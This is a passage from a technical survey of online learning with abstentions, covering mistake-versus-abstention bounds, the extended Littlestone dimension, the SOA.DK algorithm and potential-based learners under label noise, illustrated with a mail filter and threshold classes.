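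A mistake leaves only the smaller side, so it divides the volume by at least C. After k mistakes the volume has shrunk by a factor of at least C^k = R and reached its lower bound, so the learner cannot make another. An abstention removes more than a 1/C share whichever label is true, so it multiplies the volume by less than 1 − 1/C. After A abstentions the volume has shrunk by a factor of at least e^(A/C). This factor cannot exceed R, so A ≤ C ln R. Since C = R^(1/k), the learner makes at most k mistakes and abstains O(R^(1/k) log R) times, where O(·) means "at most a constant multiple of".

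When p = 10 and γ = 0.1, the quantity 1 + √p/γ is about 32.6, and a learner that never abstains makes at most 50 mistakes. With exact volumes, a learner limited to 25 mistakes abstains at most 140 times, and one limited to 10 mistakes abstains at most about 1,140 times.

Exact volumes are impractical to compute, however. Sayedi and colleagues cite a proof by Dyer and Frieze that computing the volume of such a region is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. The learner needs only the two shares, which it can estimate by drawing random weight vectors from the region and counting how many fall on each side. Lovász and Vempala had published a fast method for drawing them. For a sequence of T inputs, 16C log T vectors per answer are enough. If at most 8 log T of them fall on one side, that side almost certainly holds at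 most a 1/C share. If more than 8 log T fall on each side, each almost certainly holds at least a 1/(8C) share, so the sampling error raises the bound on abstentions by a factor of at most eight. The guarantees now hold with high probability instead of always.

The number of samples grows with C, which limits how small the budget can be. In the example, a budget of 10 mistakes and a sequence of a million inputs require about 7,200 samples per answer. With a budget of one mistake, C equals R, which is more than 10¹⁵. The method is fast when k is at least the number of dimensions p, since C is then at most 1 + √p/γ, but the number of samples rises steeply as k falls well below p.

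### Any fixed share of mistakes

For disjunctions, the fast algorithms of 2010 had much weaker mistake bounds than exponential-time methods. A learner with time to count all 2^n votes could keep to on the order of n/log n mistakes and n² abstentions, while the pair method's bound was n/3 mistakes. Demaine and Zadimoghaddam mention an earlier efficient method that reached εn mistakes for any chosen ε, but with O(n^(1/ε)) abstentions, which is O(n^20) for ε = 0.05.

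Their own paper gives two algorithms, which compare with the general one as follows.

| Method | Mistakes | Abstentions | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded groups | εn | (1/ε)^(2^O(1/ε)) · n | (1/ε)^(2^O(1/ε)) · n |
| Linear programs and sampling | O(n log log n / log n) | O(n² log log n) | n³, up to logarithmic factors |
| General threshold algorithm | O(n / log n) | O(n²) | order of 2^n |

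The method of recorded groups extends the idea of pairs. *The "Knows What It Knows" Learning Model and Extensions* (Flemotomos, 2018), a student report, works through its proof. Let q = 1/ε, so the learner may make up to n/q mistakes. The learner records groups of up to q variables, each group known to include a relevant one, and answers + with certainty on any input that contains a whole group. It also answers + if an uncertain input contains more than q undecided variables. A mistake then rules out at least q + 1 variables, so there are at most n/(q + 1) such mistakes.

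On smaller inputs, the learner looks for variables that a very large number of groups share. Suppose it has recorded the pairs {prize, winner}, {prize, lottery}, {prize, casino} and thousands of others with "prize" in them. Either "prize" is relevant or all its partners are. When a message with "prize" arrives, the learner answers +. If that is wrong, it has made one mistake and learned thousands of relevant words. With larger groups, the same mistake removes the shared variables from all of them and leaves many smaller groups that must each still include a relevant variable. The learner keeps a non-overlapping selection of these.

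If there are no widely shared variables either, the learner abstains. The label − clears every undecided variable in the input, and the label + gives it a new group to record. Because the learner stops adding groups around variables that already appear in too many, the total number of groups it ever records stays proportional to n. A mistake on shared variables creates so many smaller groups at once that it can happen only rarely. Flemotomos counts at most n/q³ such mistakes for each group size from 2 to q, and

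n/(q + 1) + (q − 1)·n/q³ < n/q.

Each abstention clears a variable or adds a group, so the number of abstentions is proportional to n as well.

The constant of proportionality is enormous, though. In Flemotomos's version it is q^(4^(q+1)), which for q = 3 is 3²⁵⁶, or about 10¹²². With 100 variables there are only about 10³⁰ inputs, so a learner that abstained once on each and remembered the label would have a better guarantee. The result matters because it limits how fast the number of abstentions grows with n. For a filter with a hundred words and a target of n/3 mistakes, the pair method, with its limit of 200 abstentions, is the sensible choice.

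The other algorithm lets the share of mistakes shrink towards zero as n grows. According to Flemotomos, it uses linear programs and uniform sampling, much like the separator method. A disjunction is a linear rule with weight 1 on each relevant variable and 0 on the rest, so labels again become linear constraints on the weights. Random points from the region that satisfies these constraints can then replace the 2^n candidate lists.

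### How few mistakes are possible

Making far fewer mistakes requires a great many abstentions, even with unlimited computation time. Demaine and Zadimoghaddam prove that any algorithm whose mistakes grow more slowly than n/log n must abstain a superpolynomial number of times (more than any fixed power of n).

The singletons from the KWIK model are enough to derive such a bound. The n variables form blocks of b variables each, with b even, and exactly half of the variables in every block are irrelevant. The adversary goes through the blocks one at a time and presents every input that contains exactly b/2 variables, all from the current block. Only the input that contains the block's irrelevant half is labeled − and all the others are labeled +, so each block gives the singleton class with the labels reversed.

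Whenever the learner abstains or answers −, the adversary gives the label +. If the learner answers + while more than one input could still be the exception, the adversary gives the label − and moves to the next block. So in each block, the learner either makes a mistake or abstains on every input but the last. If there are more blocks than permitted mistakes, the learner must get through at least one block without a mistake.

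With 100 variables in five blocks of 20, each block has 184,756 such inputs. A learner allowed four mistakes can thus be forced to abstain 184,755 times. The general threshold algorithm guarantees at most about 5.2 million abstentions with the same number of mistakes, so the best possible guarantee lies between these two numbers.

The number of inputs per block grows almost as fast as 2^b, where b is the number of variables in the block. Blocks of a·log₂ n variables therefore have close to n^a inputs each, and there are n/(a·log₂ n) of them. If the number of mistakes grows more slowly than n/log n, then for any constant a there are more blocks than mistakes once n is large enough, and the number of abstentions exceeds a bound close to n^a. Since a can be arbitrarily large, no polynomial number of abstentions is enough.

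The general algorithm achieves the limit of n/log n mistakes with about n² abstentions, so the lower bound is tight up to a constant factor for learners with unlimited time. The fast algorithm makes more mistakes by a factor of order log log n, which is between 4 and 5 for a million variables with base-2 logarithms. Nobody appears to have removed this factor since 2013, or shown that fast algorithms cannot avoid it.

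For other classes, there is evidence that fast learners must sometimes make many extra mistakes. For learners that never abstain, *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) constructs classes on which a fast algorithm exists but makes many mistakes. A fast learner with far fewer mistakes would yield quick randomised algorithms for the whole family of problems whose solutions a computer can check within a given time. Most computer scientists doubt that such algorithms exist. The theorem does not cover disjunctions or abstentions, so another fast algorithm could still avoid the log log n factor.

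## The exact number of abstentions each class requires (2016)

The bound of (k + 1)·|H|^(1/(k+1)) abstentions depends only on how many hypotheses the class contains. With one permitted mistake, the bound is 2,000 for both a million singletons and a million thresholds, although the singletons never require an abstention. The bound is infinite for an infinite class, and Sayedi and colleagues could handle only particular infinite classes, such as linear separators with a margin. Nobody had a general way to find the minimum number of abstentions for a given class, or a strategy that achieves it.

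At the 2016 Conference on Learning Theory, Zhang and Chaudhuri answered both questions for deterministic learners. They kept the model of Sayedi and colleagues, with realizable sequences and full feedback, and extended Littlestone's mistake trees to cover abstentions.

### Trees with two kinds of edge

In an ordinary mistake tree, the adversary declares each prediction wrong and follows the branch with the other label. If the learner abstains, there is no prediction to contradict, so an extended mistake tree also specifies which branch the adversary follows after an abstention. As before, the branching points are inputs, and each path ends in a hypothesis that fits all the labels along it. Each branching point has two solid edges, one for each label, and a dashed edge alongside one of them. The adversary follows a solid edge after a mistake and the dashed edge after an abstention. The paths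 may have different lengths.

Zhang and Chaudhuri draw such a tree for the four thresholds h₁ to h₄, where hᵢ assigns + to x exactly when x ≤ i. The adversary starts with the input 2 and then plays as follows.

| Input | Learner answers − | Learner answers + | Learner answers ⊥ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | True label +, go to 3 | True label −, end at h₁ | True label +, go to 3 |
| 3 | True label +, go to 4 | True label −, end at h₂ | True label +, go to 4 |
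| 4 | True label +, end at h₄ | True label −, end at h₃ | True label +, end at h₄ |

The first two columns of answers correspond to the solid edges, and the last column corresponds to the dashed edge. A learner that is not allowed any mistakes must abstain on all three inputs. A learner that answers −, ⊥ and + makes two mistakes and abstains once, and h₃ fits all the labels the learner has seen. But a learner that answers + on the first input makes one mistake and is then finished, because only h₁ assigns − to input 2.

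This tree is therefore strong against a learner allowed no mistakes but weak against a learner allowed one. The adversary does better against the second learner with the balanced tree that starts at 3 and continues with 2 or 4. Every path in that tree has two edges, so the learner must either make a mistake or abstain on each of two rounds.

Zhang and Chaudhuri call a tree (k, m)-difficult if every path with at most k solid edges has at least m edges in total. The extended Littlestone dimension, ELdim(H, k), is the largest m for which H has a (k, m)-difficult tree, or infinite if H has such a tree for every m. For the four thresholds, ELdim is 3 when k = 0 and 2 when k is 1 or more.

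Each edge of a path corresponds to a nontrivial round, one that ends in a mistake or an abstention, so ELdim counts mistakes and abstentions together. An optimal learner that makes at most k mistakes abstains at most ELdim(H, k) times, and on some sequence it must abstain at least ELdim(H, k) − k times. Rounds that the learner predicts correctly don't help the adversary, since they add labels that the final hypothesis must fit without adding a mistake or an abstention.

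Raising the mistake budget k never increases ELdim, because a tree that is difficult for k mistakes is also difficult for fewer. ELdim is never below the Littlestone dimension, since the adversary can add dashed edges to the deepest ordinary mistake tree. The two are equal when k is at least the Littlestone dimension, because Littlestone's optimal algorithm then stays within the budget without abstaining.

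### The recurrence

For a finite class, the dimension can be computed from smaller classes. Let H[x, y] again be the hypotheses that give x the label y, and let −y be the other label. If only one hypothesis is left, ELdim is 0. Otherwise

ELdim(H, 0) = 1 + max over x and y of ELdim(H[x, y], 0),

and for k ≥ 1

ELdim(H, k) = 1 + max over x and y of min{ELdim(H[x, y], k), ELdim(H[x, −y], k − 1)},

where x runs over the inputs on which H disagrees.

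The 1 stands for the current round. With no budget, the learner has to abstain on x, so the adversary picks the input and label that make the remaining rounds hardest for the learner. With a positive budget, the adversary picks x and also chooses the label y to reveal if the learner abstains. The learner then takes the smaller of the two terms in the minimum. The first is what remains if the learner abstains, which is the hypotheses that fit y and an unchanged budget. The second is what remains if the learner predicts y and is wrong.

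The recurrence omits the learner's option of predicting −y because it can't be better than abstaining. The adversary would answer with y, which would leave the same hypotheses as an abstention but one fewer permitted mistake.

Suppose the class has seven thresholds and the learner may make one mistake. The adversary presents the input 4, to which h₁, h₂ and h₃ assign − and the other four assign +, and plans to reveal + after an abstention. If the learner abstains, four thresholds remain with one permitted mistake, so there are two more nontrivial rounds. If it predicts + and the correct label is −, three thresholds remain and no further mistake is allowed, so it may have to abstain twice. Either way the total is three. No other input forces more, so ELdim is 3, compared with 6 for a learner that may make no mistakes and 2 for one that may make two.

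### The optimal learner

The learner makes the same comparison without knowing which label the adversary will reveal. Zhang and Chaudhuri call the method the extended standard optimal algorithm, or SOA.DK. It tracks the version space V and the number k of mistakes it can still make, and handles each input x as follows.

1. If all the hypotheses in V agree on x, predict their label.
2. If they disagree and k = 0, abstain.
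3. If they disagree and k ≥ 1, work out the worst future after each possible answer:
   - after +, ELdim(V[x, −], k − 1);
   - after −, ELdim(V[x, +], k − 1);
   - after ⊥, the larger of ELdim(V[x, −], k) and ELdim(V[x, +], k).
4. Give the answer with the smallest value.
5. After a mistake or an abstention, delete the hypotheses that contradict the true label. After a mistake, also lower k by one.

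(The listing in the preprint has the first test reversed, so that the learner predicts freely when the hypotheses disagree. The comment next to that line and the proof both use the order given here.)

On the seven thresholds with k = 1, the input 4 gives these values.

| Answer | What may remain | Worst future |
|---|---|---|
| + | 3 thresholds, no mistakes left | 2 |
| − | 4 thresholds, no mistakes left | 3 |
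| ⊥ | 3 or 4 thresholds, one mistake left | 2 |

The learner can answer + or abstain. The guarantee holds however it breaks ties, so it should abstain in a tie if mistakes are more harmful than abstentions.

SOA.DK also handles Littlestone's nine rules, on which the 2010 learner abstains more than necessary. With k = 2, the worst future on the sixth input is 1 if SOA.DK answers + and 2 if it answers − or ⊥, so it answers + and never has more than two nontrivial rounds. With smaller budgets, the nine rules' ELdim is 3 for k = 1 and 7 for k = 0.

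### Why no deterministic learner does better

Suppose ELdim(H, k) = m. By definition, H has a (k, m)-difficult tree. A deterministic learner's answers lead the adversary along one path of this tree, and every round on that path is nontrivial. If the learner guarantees at most k mistakes, the path has at most k solid edges, so it has at least m edges and the learner faces at least m nontrivial rounds.

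It remains to show that SOA.DK never abstains more than m times. Let ELdim(V, k) = m with k ≥ 1, take an input x on which hypotheses in the version space V disagree, and suppose that all three values in step 3 were at least m. The value for ⊥ is a maximum over labels, so V[x, y] has a (k, m)-difficult tree for some label y. The values for + and − ensure that V[x, −y] has a (k − 1, m)-difficult tree. The adversary could join the two trees under x and run the dashed edge to the side of y, so that an abstention leads into the first tree. A mistake would leave k − 1 permitted mistakes and lead into either the second tree, which is difficult with that many, or the first, which is difficult even with k. The combined tree would be (k, m + 1)-difficult, which contradicts ELdim(V, k) = m.

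At least one answer therefore has a value of m − 1 or less, and SOA.DK chooses such an answer. Each nontrivial round lowers the remaining dimension by at least one. The same argument with a single tree covers k = 0, where the learner has to abstain. After m nontrivial rounds the dimension is 0, so the surviving hypotheses agree on every input. The proof does not depend on the number of hypotheses, so it also applies to infinite classes.

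The algorithm shows what is possible but is rarely practical, because before each answer the learner has to compute up to four values of ELdim for different parts of the version space. For large budgets ELdim equals the Littlestone dimension, so a fast general method for computing ELdim would also compute the Littlestone dimension. A result by Manurangsi and Rubinstein, reported in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (Daga and Ramu, 2026), makes such a method unlikely. Under a standard conjecture about the difficulty of logic problems, even approximating the Littlestone dimension takes more than polynomial time in the size of a table that lists the whole class.

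### How many hypotheses a difficult tree needs

A bound that is easy to calculate follows from counting the hypotheses at the ends of the paths. Let N(k, t) be the smallest number of hypotheses in a (k, t)-difficult tree. For k = 0 it is t + 1, because the adversary needs one hypothesis to discard at each of t abstentions and one that survives. For k ≥ 1, one side of the root must be a (k, t − 1)-difficult tree and the other a (k − 1, t − 1)-difficult tree. Their hypotheses give the first input different labels, so no hypothesis can appear on both sides, and

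N(k, t) ≥ N(k, t − 1) + N(k − 1, t − 1).

Pascal's triangle follows the same rule. Writing C(t, i) for the number of ways to choose i things from t, the recurrence gives

N(k, t) ≥ C(t, 0) + C(t, 1) + … + C(t, k + 1).

ELdim(H, k) is therefore at most the largest t for which this sum does not exceed |H|. The sum is at least (t/(k + 1))^(k+1) when t is k + 1 or more, so t ≤ (k + 1)·|H|^(1/(k+1)). This is the same bound that Sayedi and colleagues obtained, but it covers mistakes and abstentions together. Zhang and Chaudhuri remark that the optimal solution of the egg-dropping puzzle would have led to the same improvement for finite classes.

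A particular class can still require far fewer abstentions than its size suggests. One example is the class of rules on 1,000 points in a row that assign + to one unbroken interval, which may be empty, and − to everything else. This class has 500,501 rules, so the bound for k = 0 is 500,500, but the true value is 1,000. The learner needs to abstain at most once on each point, and the adversary can force it to abstain on all of them by labelling every point −, since an interval that covers only the next point always remains possible.

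Daga and Ramu's exact formula for intervals gives a Littlestone dimension of 18 for 1,000 points. A natural learner waits for the first + and then finds both ends of the interval by binary search, but for 50,847 of the domain sizes below 100,000, the adversary can force it to make one more mistake than an optimal learner would make. Their formulas are for learners that never abstain, so they give ELdim only when the mistake budget is at least the Littlestone dimension.

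### A million thresholds

For thresholds, the counting bound is exact. Zhang and Chaudhuri show that n distinct thresholds have

ELdim(H, k) = the largest t with C(t, 0) + C(t, 1) + … + C(t, k + 1) ≤ n.

The adversary can achieve this because it can split the thresholds into a lower and an upper group of any sizes by choosing an input between two neighbouring thresholds. It gives the lower group C(t − 1, 0) + … + C(t − 1, k) thresholds, just enough for another t − 1 nontrivial rounds after a mistake. The upper group then has enough for t − 1 rounds after an abstention. Each group is a set of thresholds, so the adversary can repeat the construction.

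For a million thresholds, the exact values compare with the bound of 2010 as follows.

| Permitted mistakes (k) | Bound of 2010, abstentions only | Exact number of nontrivial rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 300 | 181 |
| 4 | about 79 | 42 |
| 9 | about 40 | 20 |
| 19 | about 40 | 19 |

For k = 1, the sum is 998,992 at t = 1,413 and 1,000,406 at t = 1,414, so the answer is 1,413. The moving-threshold learner from the egg-dropping puzzle achieves this optimum, since it makes at most one mistake and abstains at most 1,412 times. No deterministic learner that is allowed one mistake can guarantee fewer abstentions on this class.

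In the last row, the sum includes every C(t, i) and equals 2^t for t up to 20, so the largest t is log₂ n rounded down, which is 19. Daga and Ramu prove the same value for the Littlestone dimension of thresholds and credit the original result to Maass and Turán.

Reducing the mistake budget from 19 to 9 raises the maximum number of nontrivial rounds by only one, to 20, so a learner that makes all 9 mistakes abstains at most 11 times. Reducing the budget to 13 leaves the maximum at 19. If an abstention does less harm than a mistake, a learner for this class should therefore never rely on majority vote alone.

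The binomial sum also solves the egg-dropping puzzle, with k + 1 eggs and t drops, but the answer is rounded up in the puzzle and down in the learning problem. With two eggs, seven drops can distinguish only 29 possible answers, so 36 answers require an eighth drop. With 36 thresholds and one permitted mistake, the adversary can force seven nontrivial rounds, which takes 29 thresholds, but not an eighth, which would take 37. The learner avoids the eighth round because it can follow the majority without penalty when the adversary has too few hypotheses for a complete tree.

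### Infinite classes and unions of singletons

To extend the bound to infinite classes, Zhang and Chaudhuri replace |H| by a count that can stay finite. Take a complete tree of depth t with an input at each branching point and count the paths that at least one hypothesis in H fits. The tree shattering coefficient, S(H, t), is the largest such count over all trees of that depth. It is at most |H| and at most 2^t. Since every path of a difficult tree needs a hypothesis, ELdim(H, k) is at most the supremum of the values of t with

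C(t, 0) + … + C(t, k + 1) ≤ S(H, t).

If H has Littlestone dimension D, then S(H, t) is at most C(t, 0) + … + C(t, D). For a budget of D or more, the left side is larger once t exceeds D, so the bound is exactly D. For a smaller budget, this estimate of S(H, t) does not limit t, and the number of abstentions may be infinite.

If no mistakes are permitted, an infinite class always requires infinitely many abstentions. Any disputed input divides the version space into two parts, at least one of which is infinite. The adversary reveals the label that keeps an infinite part, so there will always be another disputed input.

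Unions of singletons show that a large budget may not help either. Let H contain every rule that assigns + to at most l inputs from an infinite domain and − to all the others. For the mail filter, this would mean that at most l messages are junk and that they have nothing in common. A learner that always answers − until it has seen l junk messages makes at most l mistakes and never abstains, and the Littlestone dimension is indeed l. Zhang and Chaudhuri prove that

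- ELdim(H, k) = l if k ≥ l;
- ELdim(H, k) = ∞ if k < l.

For k < l, the adversary presents a new input every time. If the learner answers −, the true label is +, and if it answers + or abstains, the true label is −. Every prediction is wrong, so a learner with a budget of k mistakes can predict at most k times and must abstain on all other inputs. At most k inputs receive the label +, which is fewer than the l that the class allows, so the sequence stays realizable however long it continues.

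With l = 20, a filter that may let 20 junk messages through never needs to refer a message to the member of staff. If it may let only 19 through, it can be forced to refer all but 19 of the first million messages, and the number of referrals keeps growing after that. The million thresholds have almost the same Littlestone dimension, 19, but allowing ten fewer mistakes there adds just one nontrivial round. The Littlestone dimension therefore does not determine how many abstentions are needed to replace mistakes.

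Some infinite classes behave better than the unions of singletons. Suppose we extend Littlestone's example from five rules that each assign + to a single input to infinitely many such rules, and keep the other four rules. The class has Littlestone dimension 2, and a learner that is allowed no mistakes may have to abstain for ever. If it is allowed one mistake, however, three nontrivial rounds are enough. The learner abstains on the sixth input, where the four other rules disagree with all the rest, and then needs at most two more nontrivial rounds, whichever group remains. When only one rule assigns + to an input, the learner answers −, and a mistake identifies that rule.

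### Learners that randomize

ELdim is the optimum only for deterministic learners, whose answers the adversary can predict. A randomized learner chooses its answer using a coin flip that the adversary cannot see, and its budget usually limits the expected number of mistakes.

*Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact smallest expected number of mistakes for learners that never abstain. Suppose the adversary walks down a mistake tree, whose paths may have different lengths, and chooses the label at each branching point by tossing a fair coin. Any prediction is wrong with probability one half, so the expected number of mistakes is half the expected length of the walk. The randomized Littlestone dimension is the largest such value over all mistake trees for H, and Filmus and colleagues show that a randomized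 learner can always match it. For a million thresholds, Daga and Ramu's formula for this dimension gives about 9.95 expected mistakes, compared with 19 for a deterministic learner.

Much less is known when the learner may abstain. Zhang and Chaudhuri prove that, for unions of singletons, even a randomized learner needs a large enough mistake budget. If its expected number of mistakes must stay at or below some k < l, the adversary can force its expected number of abstentions above any limit.

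The argument is easiest to follow with l = 20 and k = 19. The adversary knows the probability that the learner will answer −, and makes the true label + if that probability is above 0.95 and − otherwise. The true label can be + at most 19 times, since 20 such rounds would bring the expected number of mistakes above 20 × 0.95 = 19. In every other round, the learner abstains or answers + with a total probability of at least 0.05. Answering + in these rounds would be a mistake, so the probabilities of doing so can add up to at most 19. The remaining probability must come from abstentions, so the expected number of abstentions over a million messages is at least 49,980.

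A simple strategy comes very close to this. Until the learner has seen 20 junk messages, it answers − with probability 0.95 and abstains otherwise, so it makes at most 19 mistakes on average and abstains on about 50,000 of a million messages. A deterministic filter with the same budget might have to abstain on 999,981 of them. Randomizing reduces the abstentions by a factor of about 20 in this example, but their number still grows in proportion to the number of messages. The learner can also make 20 mistakes in an unlucky run. For an arbitrary class and budget, nobody appears to have found a randomized counterpart of ELdim that gives the smallest expected number of abstentions.

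## When some labels contradict every hypothesis (2016)

The results so far assume that at least one hypothesis agrees with every label. Real labels often break this assumption. A junk message may contain none of the words the filter's rules check for, or the staff member may press the wrong button. One such label can remove the best rule from the version space, and later labels can then remove all the others.

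Zhang and Chaudhuri replaced realizability with the l-bias assumption, under which the true labelling differs from some hypothesis in H on at most l points. Let H^l be the class of all such labellings. A sequence satisfies the assumption if some labelling in H^l fits it, and l = 0 is the realizable case. The learner knows l, but not the hypothesis or the points where it differs from the true labelling.

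The number l counts distinct points, not rounds. If the same unusual message arrives a thousand times, it is one exception, but its label must be the same each time. Research on combining expert advice uses the l-mistake assumption, under which some hypothesis is wrong on at most l rounds. Under that assumption, the thousand copies would count as a thousand exceptions, but two copies may have different labels, as when two members of staff disagree. Zhang and Chaudhuri show that the two assumptions coincide if each input includes its round number, since no input then appears twice.

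### Why the budget must reach l

Suppose H contains a single rule h, which labels every message legitimate, and up to three messages may be junk anyway (l = 3). A learner that always follows h makes at most three mistakes and never abstains. But if a learner is allowed only two mistakes, no finite number of abstentions is enough.

The enlarged class in this example consists of unions of at most three singletons, so the adversary's strategy from the previous section applies. The strategy works for any single rule h and any budget k < l, because the adversary can keep showing new inputs and contradict h whenever the learner follows it.

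Adding rules to H only gives the adversary more options, so on an infinite domain the budget must reach l for every class. Some infinite classes require a larger budget. For example, if H consists of the unions of at most D singletons, its Littlestone dimension is D. Allowing l exceptions enlarges H to the unions of at most l + D singletons, so the budget must reach l + D.

Randomizing does not remove either limit, for the same reason as with unions of singletons.

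### Running the optimal learner on the enlarged class

When the budget is large enough, the learner can run SOA.DK, the optimal learner of the previous section, on H^l, because a sequence with at most l exceptions is realizable for H^l. The number of nontrivial rounds is then at most ELdim(H^l, k).

It remains to bound that number. H^l is infinite whenever the domain is, even if H is finite, so counting hypotheses no longer works. Counting paths in a tree still does. In a tree of depth t, a hypothesis and a list of the steps on which the label is an exception together determine one path. There are |H| hypotheses and C(t, 0) + … + C(t, l) lists with at most l steps. ELdim(H^l, k) is therefore at most the largest t with

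C(t, 0) + … + C(t, k + 1) ≤ |H|·(C(t, 0) + … + C(t, l)).

For fixed k and l, the left side grows like t^(k+1) and the right side like t^l, so t has a limit as soon as k ≥ l. Zhang and Chaudhuri derive the simpler bound

ELdim(H^l, k) ≤ e(k + 1)·|H|^(1/(k+1−l)).

(Their proof drops a factor of e^l on the way, but the result is correct. Let r = k + 1 − l. For every i up to l, C(t, i + r) is at least ((t − k)/(k + 1))^r times C(t, i), so the condition above can hold only if t ≤ k + (k + 1)·|H|^(1/r), which is below the stated bound.)

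For a million hypotheses and three exceptions, the two versions give these limits on the number of nontrivial rounds.

| Permitted mistakes (k) | Simple bound | Counting condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | none |
| 3 | about 10.9 million | about 4.0 million |
| 4 | about 13,600 | 4,474 |
| 5 | about 1,631 | 496 |
| 8 | about 245 | 66 |

The exponent depends only on k − l, the number of mistakes left over after the exceptions. With none left over, the learner can't risk a prediction that even one remaining hypothesis contradicts, just as in the KWIK model. It also can't discard a hypothesis until four labels have contradicted it, so the limit on abstentions is about four times the size of the class. Having one mistake left over reduces that limit by a factor of almost 900.

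For an infinite class of Littlestone dimension D, the same method gives at most (k + 1)·e^((2k+2)/(k+1−l−D)) nontrivial rounds when k ≥ l + D. This bound can be very loose. With D = 2, l = 3 and k = 5, it is about 977,000 rounds, while the counting condition it is derived from allows only 69. For the class of rules that assign + to at most two inputs, the true value is 5.

A budget of l + D mistakes is enough for every class, but often more than necessary. For example, a class of a million thresholds has Littlestone dimension 19, so with three exceptions l + D is 22. But because the class is finite, allowing three mistakes is enough to give a finite bound on abstentions.

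### A learner that only counts errors

SOA.DK has to compute ELdim for parts of an infinite class before each answer. Zhang and Chaudhuri, in *A Potential-based Framework for Online Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, describe this computation as "believed to be intractable". They propose a method that replaces ELdim with a potential, a number that measures how much uncertainty remains. They use the l-mistake assumption, but the method also works under l-bias if the learner remembers the labels from its nontrivial rounds and repeats them when the same input returns.

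In the simplest version, each hypothesis has a weight equal to the number of ways it could still be the best one. Let T be the largest number of nontrivial rounds that the learner plans for, which is the limit from the counting condition. After c nontrivial rounds, a hypothesis with e errors on those rounds has weight

C(T + 1 − c, 0) + … + C(T + 1 − c, l − e).

The sum counts the ways to place its remaining exceptions, and a hypothesis with more than l errors has weight 0. The potential is the total weight. For each new input, the learner works out what the potential would be after each label and compares both values with the threshold

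C(T − c, 0) + … + C(T − c, m),

where m is the number of mistakes it may still make. (The published listing ends this sum at m − 1, but the proof needs m.) If the potential after one of the labels would be below the threshold, the learner predicts the other label. If neither would be below it, the learner abstains.

Pascal's triangle again explains the threshold. The potential starts below C(T + 1, 0) + … + C(T + 1, k + 1), and the two values for a new input add up to at most the current potential. A mistake leaves the potential below the threshold, which is the limit for one fewer round and one fewer permitted mistake. An abstention lowers the potential by at least the threshold, which is the difference between the limits for T + 1 − c and T − c rounds. The true hypothesis always keeps a weight of at least 1, so the learner has at most T nontrivial rounds.

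For example, suppose either all messages from a new sender are junk (+) or none are, with up to three exceptions. The class has two rules, the learner may make three mistakes, and T is 9. The adversary makes every round nontrivial.

| Errors of "all junk" and "none junk" | Potential after + | Potential after − | Threshold | Answer | True label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 176 | 176 | 130 | ⊥ | + |
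| 0 and 1 | 102 | 74 | 93 | + | − |
| 1 and 1 | 37 | 37 | 29 | ⊥ | + |
| 1 and 2 | 23 | 14 | 22 | + | − |
| 2 and 2 | 7 | 7 | 6 | ⊥ | + |
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 2 | 5 | + | − |
| 3 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ⊥ | + |

The learner abstains when the two rules have made the same number of errors and otherwise follows the one with fewer. After seven rounds, "none junk" has made four errors and is ruled out. "All junk" has used all three of its allowed exceptions, so the learner knows every later label. By then, the learner has made three mistakes and abstained four times.

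If a deterministic learner never abstains, an adversary that contradicts it every time can force seven mistakes, because one of the two rules is wrong on at most three of any seven labels. In general, Filmus and colleagues show that such a learner makes about 2l mistakes in the worst case, plus terms that depend on the Littlestone dimension. For a finite class, allowing abstentions reduces the number of mistakes to l, the lowest possible.

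The right-hand column of the table for a million hypotheses gives the method's limit on nontrivial rounds. Zhang and Chaudhuri state the simpler bound (k + 1)·|H|^(1/(k+1−l)), but their calculation just before it gives that expression multiplied by e. Without the factor e, the bound is slightly too small in some cases. For k = l = 3 and a million hypotheses, it gives 4,000,000, but the planned limit is 4,000,001.

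Unlike SOA.DK, the learner does not use the structure of the class. Its potential depends only on how many errors each hypothesis has made, not on how the hypotheses could disagree in future. On Littlestone's nine rules, with no exceptions and two permitted mistakes, the learner guarantees at most three nontrivial rounds, while SOA.DK guarantees at most two.

Like the general algorithm of 2010, the method takes time proportional to |H| per answer, because the learner must keep an error count for every hypothesis. For infinite classes, Zhang and Chaudhuri define a potential with one term for every possible labelling of the nontrivial inputs so far. After 40 nontrivial rounds there are more than a trillion labellings, and each term requires computing a Littlestone dimension, so this version is mainly of theoretical interest.

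They also give a version with exponential weights, in which each error multiplies a hypothesis's weight by a fixed factor below 1. This version extends the weighted majority method to learners that may abstain, and its guarantee has the same form.

### Choosing l

Both methods need the value of l in advance. SOA.DK uses it to build the enlarged class, and the potential method uses it in every weight.

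If the assumed value of l is too low, the guarantees no longer hold, and the learner may not notice before it makes a mistake. Suppose that the learner assumes l = 0 for the four thresholds h₁ to h₄ and is allowed no mistakes. The true rule is h₄, but the member of staff mislabels the input 3 as −, so the learner deletes h₃ and h₄. It then abstains on the input 2, sees the correct label + and deletes h₁. Only h₂ remains, so the learner answers − on the input 4, which is a mistake. The correct label + then rules out h₂, leaving the version space empty, and the algorithm does not specify what to do next.

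Setting l too high keeps the guarantee but increases the number of abstentions. With a million hypotheses and k = 5 permitted mistakes, the counting condition gives 31 nontrivial rounds for l = 0, 496 for l = 3, about 5,480 for l = 4 and about 6 million for l = 5. If the only information available is that the exceptions won't exceed the mistake budget, setting l = k is safe but gives the weakest of these bounds.

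Filmus and colleagues give a randomized learner that never abstains and doesn't need to be told l. It combines the optimal strategies for all values of l, and its expected number of mistakes is only slightly higher than if l were given in advance. That number still grows with l, so the method can't keep to a fixed budget of mistakes. Zhang and Chaudhuri leave open whether a different potential would give a learner that can abstain and needs no such parameters.

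The l-bias assumption suits rare exceptions better than a steady rate of error. If the staff member mislabels one message in a thousand, a million messages contain about 1,000 exceptions, so both l and the mistake budget must grow with the sequence. Other approaches to imperfect hypotheses measure regret, which is the learner's loss beyond that of the best hypothesis, or assume that label errors are random. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) makes the latter assumption for thresholds.

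## A fixed price for each abstention (1957–2026)

When label errors occur at a steady rate, an alternative to an ever-larger mistake budget is to give the learner a penalty of 1 for each mistake and a fixed penalty c, between 0 and 1, for each abstention. The learner tries to keep the total penalty low.

### Chow's rule

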